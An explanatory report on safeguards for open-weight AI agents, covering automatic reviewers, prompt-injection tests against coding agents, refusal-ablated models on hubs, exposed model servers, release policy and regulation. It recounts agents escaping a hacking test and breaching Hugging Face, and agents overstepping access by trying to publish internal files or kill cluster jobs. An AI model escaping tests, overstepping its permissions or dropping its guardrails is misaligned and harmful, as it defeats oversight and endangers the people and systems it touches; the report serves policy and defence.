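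How much a reviewer adds also depends on the model it supervises. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, tried to hijack coding agents by planting instructions in material they would read, running 72 scenarios ten times each. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access in Codex and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer on. Against Anthropic's latest models, an average of 0.09% succeeded without the reviewer and none with it. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI updated its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. The test included no open-weight models. A deployer whose model is easier to hijack has more to gain from a reviewer, but shouldn't expect it to make that model as resistant as one that is harder to hijack.

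#### Running a classifier on one's own machine

Auto mode's reviewer runs on Anthropic's servers, but someone running an open-weight agent has to supply a second model as the reviewer. OpenClaw's optional review mode uses such a model, which can allow a command, refuse it or pass it to a person. It gives a reason when it refuses, so the agent can look for a safer method. If the deployer uses the same tampered or badly fine-tuned model as both agent and reviewer, the reviewer may miss the same problems as the agent.

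Several developers also publish classifiers with open weights for others to host. Meta's Llama Guard sorts requests and answers into categories of harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads the deployer's written policy and reasons about whether a text breaks it. That makes it easier to adapt to, say, a bank's rules for its customer-service agent, but reasoning takes more computing power than sorting. A small company may need a second expensive processor to run it, or may have to accept slower answers.

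A content classifier of this kind checks whether a request is harmful, while an action reviewer such as auto mode mostly checks whether the user wanted what the agent is about to do. A company with a public chatbot needs the classifier because a customer who asks the agent to write fraudulent emails does want them. It also needs the action reviewer because a harmless-looking web page might cause the agent to send out the customer list. Both work only while the deployer keeps them running.

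### Which users do the defaults protect?

Default settings give careful deployers a tested starting point, which they can make mandatory for their staff. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company requires its employees' agents to stay in a sandbox and blocks unwanted network destinations. An organisation that uses OpenCode can add prohibitions that override any project's settings. These restrictions hold because the organisation, not the employee, controls the configuration.

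Protective defaults help careless deployers most, because they are the least likely to add protection themselves. Much of the harm that defaults prevent is accidental. At Anthropic, one agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public website. Another tried to stop processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automatic reviewer blocked both agents. Under OpenClaw's default permissions, nothing would have checked an open-weight agent's actions before they ran.

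Defaults can also protect a deployer from other people. Instead of downloading a model, the bank fraudster might send requests to a company's badly configured agent, or plant instructions where the agent will read them. OpenClaw warns that if several people can message one agent, each of them can direct it to do anything it has permission to do. For an agent that serves the public, OpenClaw suggests a sandbox and no access to files or commands. A careless owner who connects a personal assistant to a busy company chat won't get these restrictions unless they know to set them up.

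This protection disappears when the abuser installs the software. OpenClaw already runs commands without asking, so even an unskilled abuser has nothing to switch off. With Codex, the same person would have to grant network access and answer some prompts, or find the launch option that removes them. That might take a few minutes with the manual, which could deter someone acting on impulse but hardly anyone who has already set up a model at home.

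An abuser might not need to disable an automatic reviewer that checks for the user's consent. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, someone has hijacked it, or the model pursues a goal of its own. The list doesn't include malicious users. If the fraudster tells the agent to email several thousand bank customers, the emails match the user's instructions. Auto mode does have a few prohibitions that instructions can't override, such as sending secrets to an outside site, but the user can switch to another mode.

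Skilled abusers can do without the scaffold, because the basic agent loop takes little code to write. Local logs don't help against them either. OpenClaw stores a record of each session on the owner's disk, and Codex doesn't export its logs unless the user sets that up. In both cases the abuser holds the record and can delete it.

### Could anyone make the defaults stick?

A user can replace any part of a scaffold, so proposals for lasting defaults rely instead on the model's weights, a cryptographic signature or the chip.

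#### Training the model to expect confirmation

A developer can train a model to wait for approval before a payment, a deletion or a mass mailing. If a careless deployer runs the model in a scaffold with no confirmation step, the agent will still ask for approval. Plaut's experiments suggest that this behavior can persist through later training for helpfulness.

An abuser's scaffold could approve every step automatically even if the developer required approvals to be digitally signed by a trusted program. A language model can't reliably do the arithmetic needed to check a signature, so it would have to call a tool, and the abuser controls the tools. Even honest users may want to remove the approval requirement, because an agent that stops to ask is no use for overnight work.

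A model with this training is still a fully open release. The training adds a default to the weights, which careless deployers will probably keep but abusers won't.

#### Signed builds

A signed build comes with proof of who made it. The publisher runs the file through a function that produces a short fingerprint, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The user's computer checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed even one character of the file, the fingerprint no longer matches and the check fails.

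When a person approves a script, the OpenClaw scaffold records a fingerprint of the file where it can. If the contents change before the script starts, OpenClaw refuses to run it, so the approval covers only what the person saw.

Signatures on weights and scaffolds would help deployers avoid altered copies, such as those with refusals removed or a hidden flaw added. They don't show whether the original is safe. They also don't stop people who want an altered version, because the owner of an ordinary computer decides whether to check signatures. Signatures would stop abusers only if the machine itself blocked unsigned software, as some phones and games consoles do.

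A signature that users can choose whether to check leaves the model entirely open. But if the machine runs only versions that a developer has signed, users can still inspect the weights but can no longer change the model and run the result. That removes one of the main reasons for publishing weights, and it would work only if abusers had no ordinary computers to use instead.

#### Weights that run only inside verified hardware

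The strongest proposal keeps the weights encrypted. Some processors have a protected area that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. When a program starts there, the chip produces a signed report of which software has loaded. The developer's server checks the report and sends the decryption key only if the software is an approved scaffold with its classifier and confirmation steps in place, so a user who changes the scaffold doesn't get the key. Once decrypted, the weights are readable only inside the protected area.

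If the hardware stays secure, keeping the model's weights in a protected area of it would guard against both kinds of abuser. Nobody outside that area could read or edit the weights, which would keep the runtime controls attached to the model and prevent tampering. A hospital could still keep patient records on its own machines, which is one of the benefits people want from open weights.

This approach is vulnerable because the likely attacker owns the machine. Chip makers build these protected areas largely to keep out remote intruders and other people in a shared data centre, but an abuser could spend months working on a processor at home. One success would be enough, because whoever extracted the weights could post them for everyone. Users would also need suitable chips and would depend on the developer's server to keep issuing keys. The approved scaffold would still have to detect misuse,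 and classifiers that do this on hosted models sometimes fail.

This would resemble a hosted model installed on the customer's premises. It wouldn't be an open release, because the download is useless without the developer's permission and nobody can change the model. A developer might reasonably choose it for a model too dangerous to publish openly, but it would do nothing about the open-weight models people have already downloaded.

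## Which controls lie outside the user's machine?

Someone who runs an ordinary downloaded model on a private computer still depends on other people. A bank fraudster, for example, needs a site that offers the model, a computer that can run it, an email account to send from, a web page to collect the passwords and a bank that accepts them. Other people control most of these and can refuse access, even if the fraudster has tampered with the model.

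### Getting the model from a hub

Hugging Face, the dominant hub for open-weight models, lets any member publish a model and anyone download most models without an account, according to Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*. The hub therefore has more control over which models it lists than over who downloads them.

The number of listed models without refusals has grown quickly. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) put the number with refusal ablated at more than 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. A count that used a wider set of labels came to more than 6,500 in July, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...*

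Hugging Face's rules forbid content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. An archived copy of the rules, ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, shows that the company can remove such content and suspend the accounts behind it. It is unclear whether a model whose refusals have been removed breaks these rules. Such a model will write malware if asked, but it will also answer a nurse's question about overdoses, and whoever removed the refusals may not have designed it for attacks.

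In practice, whether Hugging Face removes a model may depend on how the uploader describes it. In early October 2026, the site took down a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Another GLM-5.3 without refusals, from the same uploader but with a less explicit name, stayed available to users who accepted certain conditions. Enforcement was inconsistent even on names and descriptions, though. Stokel-Walker found other models on the site that their uploaders openly marketed for attacks, including one whose makers said they had tested it by having it write working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't explain why it had removed only the one. If removal depends on the label, an uploader can avoid it by giving the same weights a blander name.

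A hub can also act against a model without removing it. An older Hugging Face text lists lowering the model's visibility in feeds, asking its owner to make it private, and gating it, which requires users to request access or accept terms. Gating gives the hub a record of which accounts obtained the model, and it takes a legitimate researcher a few minutes.

Stricter proposals have greater drawbacks. A hub could let only verified members publish, but Clubic points out that this would make it harder for independent researchers and hobbyists to take part. Security researchers also share attack code so that others can fix the flaws it exploits. GitHub, the main site for sharing software, tries to allow for this by making its restrictions on such code temporary where it can, contacting project owners and hearing appeals.

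#### What removal achieves once copies exist

In November 2026 a security company found five uploads on Hugging Face with harmful model files. Two contained a Windows trojan, and the other three contained hidden instructions meant to make agents fetch and run a script. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November. But *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that an identical copy of one file was still available that day from Ollama, another hub, whose page showed 173 downloads. Disabling the uploads also didn't remove the copies people had already downloaded.

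Cornelißen recognised the copy because its fingerprint matched the harmful file's. Hubs could exchange the fingerprints of files they remove and catch exact copies automatically. This wouldn't stop a determined uploader, who could change the fingerprint by compressing the weights or altering a single number.

In a larger example, the image-model hub Civitai changed its rules in 2025 and then deleted at least 50,000 models made to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced about 5,000 of them, roughly a tenth, to Hugging Face, where users had uploaded them again. More may have reappeared elsewhere, but the rest became harder to find, at least for people who only looked on the two best-known sites.

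Removal therefore works best against people who want a finished model and won't search long for one. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but he distinguished this from offering the resulting models to everyone. Speed also matters, because a hub that removes a model on its first day may leave only a few copies in circulation, far fewer than if it waits until a journalist asks about the model.

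### Finding a computer that can run it

The largest models need hardware that few people own. A model with N parameters stored at b bits each takes up

$$\text{memory in bytes}=\frac{N\times b}{8}$$

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Spheron, a company that rents out chips. The weights alone therefore need at least 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At four bits per parameter, the files would take up 1.4 terabytes, but Moonshot stores only most of the weights that way and keeps the rest at higher precision, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*.

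The model also needs memory for its context, and these chips usually come in machines of eight. The smallest set-up Spheron describes with one common 80-gigabyte chip uses 32 of them. AMD, a chip maker, fitted the model onto eight of its own chips, which each have much more memory. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving many users, according to Northflank, another hosting company.

Kimi K3 can run from a computer's ordinary memory, but slowly. The model uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token, or about 52 gigabytes at four bits each. If the memory can deliver 576 gigabytes a second, the model can't produce more than 576 ÷ 52, or about 11 tokens a second. An agent would need at least 25 hours to write a million tokens. Featherless, which made the speed estimate, says this speed is fine for overnight jobs but not for an agent. Featherless sells hosted access, so it has a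 reason to say so. A patient abuser testing attacks on a private copy of some software might not mind the wait.

Most people who want the full model will rent, in one of two ways. The first is to rent chips and load the weights onto them. At the roughly $1.50 per chip-hour implied by the retraining costs in Maiwald and colleagues' study, 32 chips would cost about $48 an hour, or $1,150 a day, which an organised criminal group could afford. The company renting out the chips can check who is paying, but it doesn't normally see what its customers ask their models to do.

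Instead of running the model themselves, users can send requests to a company that already runs it. This is cheaper and takes no skill, but the host receives every request, so it can filter requests and ban users just as the developer of a closed model can.

### What hosts do with that control

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware called LAMEHUG, which sent requests to an open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face's hosted service and ran the returned commands on the infected computer. The attackers needed working access keys, which a host can cancel once it learns attackers are using them. Filtering the requests would have been harder, because administrators also use commands that collect information about a computer.

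Bans and identity checks also fail when abusers use other people's accounts. In October 2026, intruders stole keys that developers had stored with OpenCode to access OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Several developers then received bills for requests they hadn't made. Clubic reports that at least nine AI development platforms disclosed break-ins that month. The stolen keys were for closed models, but a stolen key for a hosted open-weight model would work the same way.

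Some hosts choose not to filter. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that rents out versions of GLM-5.3 and other models with their refusals removed. Its co-founder says that defenders need to imitate attackers to keep up with them. Customers can add their own moderation, but the company had not introduced robust identity checks. A service like this supplies both the modified model and the hardware to run it, so an unskilled abuser needs only an account. Identity checks would be a relatively small burden on legitimate customers here, because a security company can usually show who it is.

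Hosts don't always enforce their own policies. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, audited apps that members run on Hugging Face's own computers and found that only 3% moderated what they produced, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Seven of the nine most popular image-editing apps undressed a woman in a test picture, although Hugging Face forbids sexual images made without consent. These apps were image tools, not agents, but Hugging Face, like a host of language models, had the access it needed to filter their output and a rule that called for doing so.

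### How smaller models erode the barrier

A model's size is a barrier to misuse only if the model is large. By the formula above, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The head of an AI security company told WXXI News that a $400 laptop is now enough to remove a model's refusals, though a laptop like that could only handle a small model.

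Small models are worse agents than large ones, and compression usually makes a model somewhat less accurate, so errors add up over a long task. Still, a small model can write a fraudster's emails. Hacking takes more skill, but small and compressed models are catching up there too.

In September 2026, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on known flaws in the Chrome browser. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Mythos. Running the full GLM-5.3 takes an enormous amount of computing power, but a lighter version, GLM-5.3-Flash, also combined known flaws into working attacks, for about $20 in tokens. After Anthropic ablated the models' refusals, the lighter version refused 14% of harmful requests and the full one refused 6%.

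Anthropic competes with Z.AI and favours stricter rules, so it has an interest in this result. But the US government's CAISI had come to a similar view of the full model. If developers keep fitting more ability into lighter models, the hardware barrier will protect against any given level of skill for only a limited time. Compression will speed this up less for Kimi K3 than it did for older models, because most of its weights are already at four bits and halving them again would still leave around 700 gigabytes.

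#### Using somebody else's machine

An abuser can also get by without their own hardware or a hosting company by finding a model that its owner has left open to the internet. Ollama, which also runs a hub, makes a popular program for running open-weight models at home or at work. By default, only the owner's computer can reach the model, but owners can open it to outsiders, and many do without requiring a login.

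*Silent Brothers*, a study by the security company SentinelOne and the internet-mapping company Censys, found 175,108 such machines in 130 countries over 293 days. More than a third appeared only once, while 13% accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. About 5,000 were both highly capable and highly available, and were online 87% of the time on average.

Most of these machines ran modest models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the compression formats the researchers recorded used four bits. An abuser who finds one can send it as many requests as it can handle, while the owner pays for the electricity. SentinelOne considers this particularly useful for spam and phishing, which depend more on volume than on a highly capable model.

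Over 48% of the machines advertised support for tool calls. This label means that the model can write a tool call, but a scaffold still has to carry it out. SentinelOne treats the label as a sign that the machines could run code and operate other systems, which the label alone doesn't show. However, an abuser could supply the scaffold and use the stranger's machine only for the model. The agent would then act from the abuser's computer with a model that nobody is monitoring.

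The researchers could read the system prompts on roughly a quarter of the models they observed, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity, according to a news report on LexisNexis. That is about 2% of all the models observed (0.25 × 0.075), but the prompts on the rest are unknown. A permissive prompt doesn't prove that anyone used it to do harm, but at least 201 machines used a standard prompt that told the model to drop its guardrails, which shows intent to run it without them.

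A cloud company can disable an exposed machine that it hosts. Nobody has comparable power over a computer in a private home. The researchers couldn't classify the network for 16% to 19% of the machines, depending on the method.

### Defences at the services an agent acts on

However the fraudster gets the model, the emails have to pass through a mail provider and the stolen passwords have to work at the bank. Controls at these points don't depend on which model the agent uses or what anyone has done to its weights.

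Rate limits are among the simplest controls outside the user's machine. If a mail provider lets a new account send 100 messages a day, one account would need 50 days to reach 5,000 customers, but 50 accounts could do it in one. The limit protects people only if accounts are hard to obtain, so providers combine it with identity checks, such as confirming a phone number or an official document. These checks matter more when an agent can fill in sign-up forms all night.

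Identity checks harm some people who have done nothing wrong. They exclude those without the right documents and expose whistleblowers and others who need to stay anonymous. They also create stores of personal data that thieves can steal. It makes sense to ask for more proof of identity as the possible harm from misuse grows. A provider might let anyone write to a few friends, and ask for proof only from someone who wants to write to thousands of strangers.

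#### Should agents identify themselves?

Many services try to tell people from programs, partly by checking which network a visitor comes from. A visitor on a home connection looks more like a person than one in a data centre does. SentinelOne warns that attackers can exploit this by routing their traffic through exposed machines in private homes to get past bot checks.

An agent with a verified identity signs its requests with a key that its operator has registered, so the website knows who is responsible for it. The website can then give a known travel company's agent generous limits and cut off an operator whose agents misbehave.

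A signature doesn't show that an agent's purpose is harmless, and an abuser can leave it off and have the agent pose as a person. Signed identities therefore restrict abusers only if the site also treats unsigned automation with more suspicion, and the site must still be able to recognise that automation. So far, the argument for signed identities rests on how they would work, not on measured reductions in misuse.

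Websites' identity checks on agents could also harm the people who benefit most from open weights. If someone runs an agent at home to compare train fares, websites may block it because it doesn't come from an operator they recognise. If the agent identifies itself with the same key everywhere, websites can combine their records to track its owner across the internet. A separate key for each site would reduce the tracking but make it harder to ban an abuser from several sites at once.

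#### Ordinary security

In July 2026, conventional defences failed to keep OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face but limited the damage. The agents got in through a malicious dataset and reached some internal datasets and several access credentials. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models. The measures that limited the damage would have worked the same way against an open-weight agent.

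Hugging Face has since extended its monitoring, tightened its network controls and begun replacing administrators' access tokens more often, so that a stolen one soon stops working. GitHub made similar changes to npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, by cancelling old tokens, shortening the life of new ones and making publishing harder. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of public policy, said on a podcast quoted by Clubic that not every platform can afford this much monitoring.

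In the bank fraud, the best protection is a login that doesn't depend on a password. With a passkey, the customer's device holds a secret key that it uses only with the bank's real web address, so a fake page collects nothing it can reuse. The bank can also delay large payments to new recipients, which inconveniences honest customers but gives a victim time to notice the fraud.

Detection also takes away the cheap retries that make a mediocre agent dangerous. Suppose an agent has a chance p of breaking into a network on each attempt, and defenders notice a failed attempt and lock the agent out with probability d. If the agent keeps trying until it succeeds or gets locked out, and the attempts are independent, its chance of eventually succeeding is

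$$P=\frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-d)}$$

Kimi K3 completed the British and American institutes' simulated attack in one of ten attempts, so assume that each attempt has a 10% chance of success. If nobody is watching, the agent can keep trying and always gets in eventually. If defenders catch half of the failed attempts, and each catch ends the attack, its chance of getting in falls to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or 18%. An agent that succeeds seven times in ten, like the best closed model in that test, would still have an 82% chance against the same defenders. Real attempts aren't independent, and a good defender may also interrupt an attack that would have succeeded. Even so, monitoring that only catches failures will protect less as open-weight agents become more likely to succeed on the first attempt, and defenders will have to rely more on fixing the flaws that agents exploit.

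## When should weights be released if no built-in safeguard is reliable?

Fixing the flaws that agents exploit takes time, and a developer can give defenders some of that time by delaying publication of a model's weights. Publication is the last decision the developer controls, so what it publishes, when, and to whom matters more when it can rely less on refusal and filtering.

### Steps short of full release

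The UK AI Security Institute describes release as a continuum from fully closed to fully open. A developer can begin with hosted access, watch how people use the model, and move to the next stage only if it finds the results acceptable. Moonshot did this briefly with Kimi K3, offering it as a hosted service for at least a week before releasing the weights. During that time, the British and American institutes found that the model could sometimes complete a simulated network attack by itself. Moonshot published the weights anyway. It may have judged the risk acceptable, but a trial period protects people only if a bad enough result would stop the release.

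A developer who hosts a model before releasing its weights also learns more about jailbreaks than about tampering, because hosted users can't edit the weights. An abuser who plans to edit them has good reason to wait for the release and avoid revealing the plan earlier.

The next step is release to vetted users. Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations doing defensive security work, and kept it on servers where it could cancel their access. Writing about downloadable models, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, suggest that some future weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. This is riskier than vetted hosting because a single leak turns it into a full release. If each of n recipients has a probability q of leaking the file, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is

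$$P=1-(1-q)^n$$

If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients and 63% with a hundred. A developer could reasonably share weights with a few testing laboratories, but not with every hospital or security team that might want them.

A developer can also delay publication until defenders have had time to prepare. According to Ding and Anderson, Z.AI carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Warnings like these help with flaws that nobody has fixed yet. They help less when a fix exists but computer owners haven't installed it, and GLM-5.3 later proved good at turning known Chrome flaws into working attacks. How long to delay therefore depends on how quickly people install updates as well as how quickly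 programmers write them.

Developers can also publish a weaker model than the one they have, as Moonshot and Tencent did when they reduced their models' hacking ability. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing hacking material from training strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness, though it can't eliminate the risk. Alibaba went further and launched its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, a notable change for a company whose open-weight models are among the most downloaded in the world.

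The UK AI Security Institute's researchers think the two most important measures are filtering the training data to reduce the risk of a release, and auditing the model with full access to its weights to measure that risk. They also consider withholding a high-risk model's weights a strong defence. These were best guesses from 2025, and the institute says further research could change them.

### The case for publishing

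*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers dated 24 July, makes the broadest case for openness. Cybersecurity Dive counted 76 signatory companies at first, and the list later grew to more than 200. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend although they sell mostly closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026), but Anthropic didn't.

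The signers argue that open weights let small firms and public institutions use advanced AI without paying top prices for every task, give customers control of their data, and stop a few suppliers from dominating the market. They accept that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say closed models aren't safe by default either, because someone may steal or misuse them, or they may fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They add that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

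The economic benefit is harder to show than the benefit to safety research. Özcan and her co-authors at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, found few studies of what open-weight models add to the economy, so they inferred it from studies of open science and open-source software. Because Qi and colleagues could download the models protected by TAR and RepNoise and attack them, they could show that both safeguards were weaker than their inventors believed.

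#### Hugging Face's investigation

An incident from a few days before the letter illustrates the signers' argument about defenders. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. To reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events, Hugging Face needed to give a model large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. It first tried leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

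Hugging Face's staff then ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. Agents built on the model worked out the timeline of the attack, identified the stolen credentials, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions*, OpenAI had switched off its models' safeguards for a hacking test, and the agents escaped while looking for the test's answers. The attacker was therefore running unrestricted closed models, while the defender could only get restricted ones.

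People drew different lessons from this. CNA quotes Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, as saying that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers have capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, told CNA that AI companies should give trusted users more access instead of dropping their safeguards. Hugging Face says that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready before an incident, one that they can run themselves.

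OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which might have solved the problem if it had happened earlier. But vetted access wouldn't have kept the stolen credentials on Hugging Face's own machines, and a small company may not think to apply until it is under attack.

The case is strong evidence that defenders benefit from having some capable open-weight models, but weaker evidence for publishing every new one. GLM-5.2 was already public and wasn't the most capable model available, yet it was good enough for the job. If Z.AI had withheld a more dangerous successor, Hugging Face could still have used GLM-5.2. Supporters of openness can answer that defenders will need better models as attackers get them, and that stopping an attack in progress is probably harder than reading a log.

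### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied to the letter three days after its date. He wrote that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He also agreed with the signers that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He disagreed with their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

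His main example is biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He points to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* extends the argument beyond biology and says attackers generally have the advantage.

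The risk of misuse in biology is a stronger reason to withhold weights than the risk of hacking. A software defender can use the same model as the attacker to find a flaw first, and can send the fix to millions of computers in a day. Biology has no equivalent of a software update. Releasing a model that is good at hacking but bad at virology could therefore be reasonable, while releasing one with the opposite skills could be reckless. Hacking is still a risk, because defenders lose when people don't install the fix, and attackers are already using open weights. Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

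Amodei wants mandatory tests for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, and for alignment problems, before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He says the testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree to it because biological weapons threaten China too.

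Anthropic sells closed models, so it could benefit commercially from rules that burden open ones. Many of the letter's signers sell chips, computing or hosting, so they gain when people run their own models. We can't tell from these interests who is right about viruses.

Testing could settle part of the dispute by showing whether a tampered model helps a novice through the steps of making a weapon. But it can't show how much faster defenders would work with the same model, or how many people would try to misuse it. Somebody still has to decide how much ability is too much, and the two sides could draw different conclusions from the same test result.

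### Small steps can add up

Developers often decide whether to release weights by considering marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools make possible. OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning for gpt-oss, as did Thinking Machines Lab for Inkling. The reasoning makes sense for a single decision, because if anyone can already download an equally capable model, withholding another deprives legitimate users of some benefit and prevents very little misuse.

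The trouble comes when developers repeat it. Suppose each one publishes only if its model adds no more than ε to the best ability already available. If the starting level is A₀, the level after n releases can be as high as

$$A_n=A_0+n\varepsilon$$

Every developer can truthfully say that its own release added little risk, but there is no limit on the total risk from all releases. Özcan and colleagues call the comparison a moving target. They also object that OpenAI made the comparison under its own internal rules without outside oversight, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similar models within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

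The chain could be short, judging by scores on ExploitBench, the test of Chrome vulnerabilities. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, and Kimi K3, released a month later, scored 32.2%. Six more steps of 7.8 points would take open-weight models past the 76.2% that the leading American models scored in the same assessment. Real progress won't be so even, and people may disagree about whether 7.8 points is a small step.

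One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. Suppose developers had agreed in June 2026 to hold a fresh review of any open-weight model that scored more than 15 points above GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 would not have needed one. A second increase of the same size would have brought the score to 40%, 15.6 points above the baseline, and triggered a review. The reviewers might still approve the model, for example because browsers had become harder to attack, but they would have to consider the whole increase since June.

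A developer that compares its open weights with a closed model's full abilities may conclude that releasing them adds no risk, even though the public can reach the closed model only through classifiers and account checks. Moonshot's stated standard for Kimi K3.1 Pro, that it should remain behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, has this weakness. It would let open weights become more capable without limit as closed models improve. A fairer comparison would use what an abuser can actually get from each model.

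An absolute limit avoids the problem of small steps, and OpenAI's internal rules include one in the "High" level for biology. But if only some developers observe the limit, another may publish a model above it. The next developer can then correctly say that its own model adds no marginal risk.

### What if a rival publishes anyway?

The same difficulty gives developers a reason not to withhold weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes this as a failure of governance in which one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

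Withholding a model is worth much less when rivals are likely to release similar ones. Suppose, for illustration, that four rivals could each match a model within six months, and that each independently has a 30% chance of publishing the result. The chance that none of them does is 0.7⁴, or 24%. The developer that withholds its model therefore gives up the benefits of release for certain, in return for about a one in four chance of keeping that level of ability off public model hubs for half a year. If each rival's chance of publishing fell to 10%, the chance that none does would rise to 0.9⁴, or 66%.

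Rivals' release decisions affect one another. Publishing a strong model gives competitors something to build on and a reason to publish theirs. Withholding one can have the opposite effect, especially if the developer explains why. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot all held something back within a short period in autumn 2026, which is some evidence that restraint can spread. But they did so amid signals from the Chinese government, so their competitors' example may have had little influence.

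Even if a rival does publish its weights, the delay has some value. A few months are enough to fix many software flaws, if someone uses the time to do so, but not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

Governments face a similar argument. A week after Kimi K3's launch, a Semafor columnist wrote that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would be futile to enforce, and that it would be better to prepare for a world in which anyone can download a powerful model without guardrails. Amodei also rejects banning American businesses from using these models, because the people who would misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), senators warned the administration that unpredictable limits on American models encourage customers to adopt Chinese open-weight ones.

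Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course. Common standards would sort models by capability and set stricter release conditions for more capable ones. Developers would invest more in tamper-resistant safeguards, and governments would strengthen defenses where harm would occur, for instance by screening DNA orders more rigorously. The proposal addresses the weakness of acting alone, but it leaves out the hardest details, which are how capable a model must be to move into a stricter tier and what would make a developer in another country comply.

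### What the law requires in December 2026

Some of these ideas are already law, mostly in the form of duties to test and disclose.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The Act exempts models under free and open licences from some paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk.

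A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the Act. Özcan and colleagues explain that open-weight models are so hard to monitor after release that the Code encourages their developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. The Act also empowers the European Commission to ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but if the weights have already been published, this could do little more than get the model delisted.

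#### American states

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on advanced AI that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 came first and requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* summarises as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The law also applies to large developers that publish weights, because its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. But a developer that has made the required disclosures doesn't need the state's permission to publish weights.

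SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese models were trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and says that none released by 20 October had reached 10²⁶. The strongest Chinese open-weight models may therefore exceed the EU's threshold but fall well below California's.

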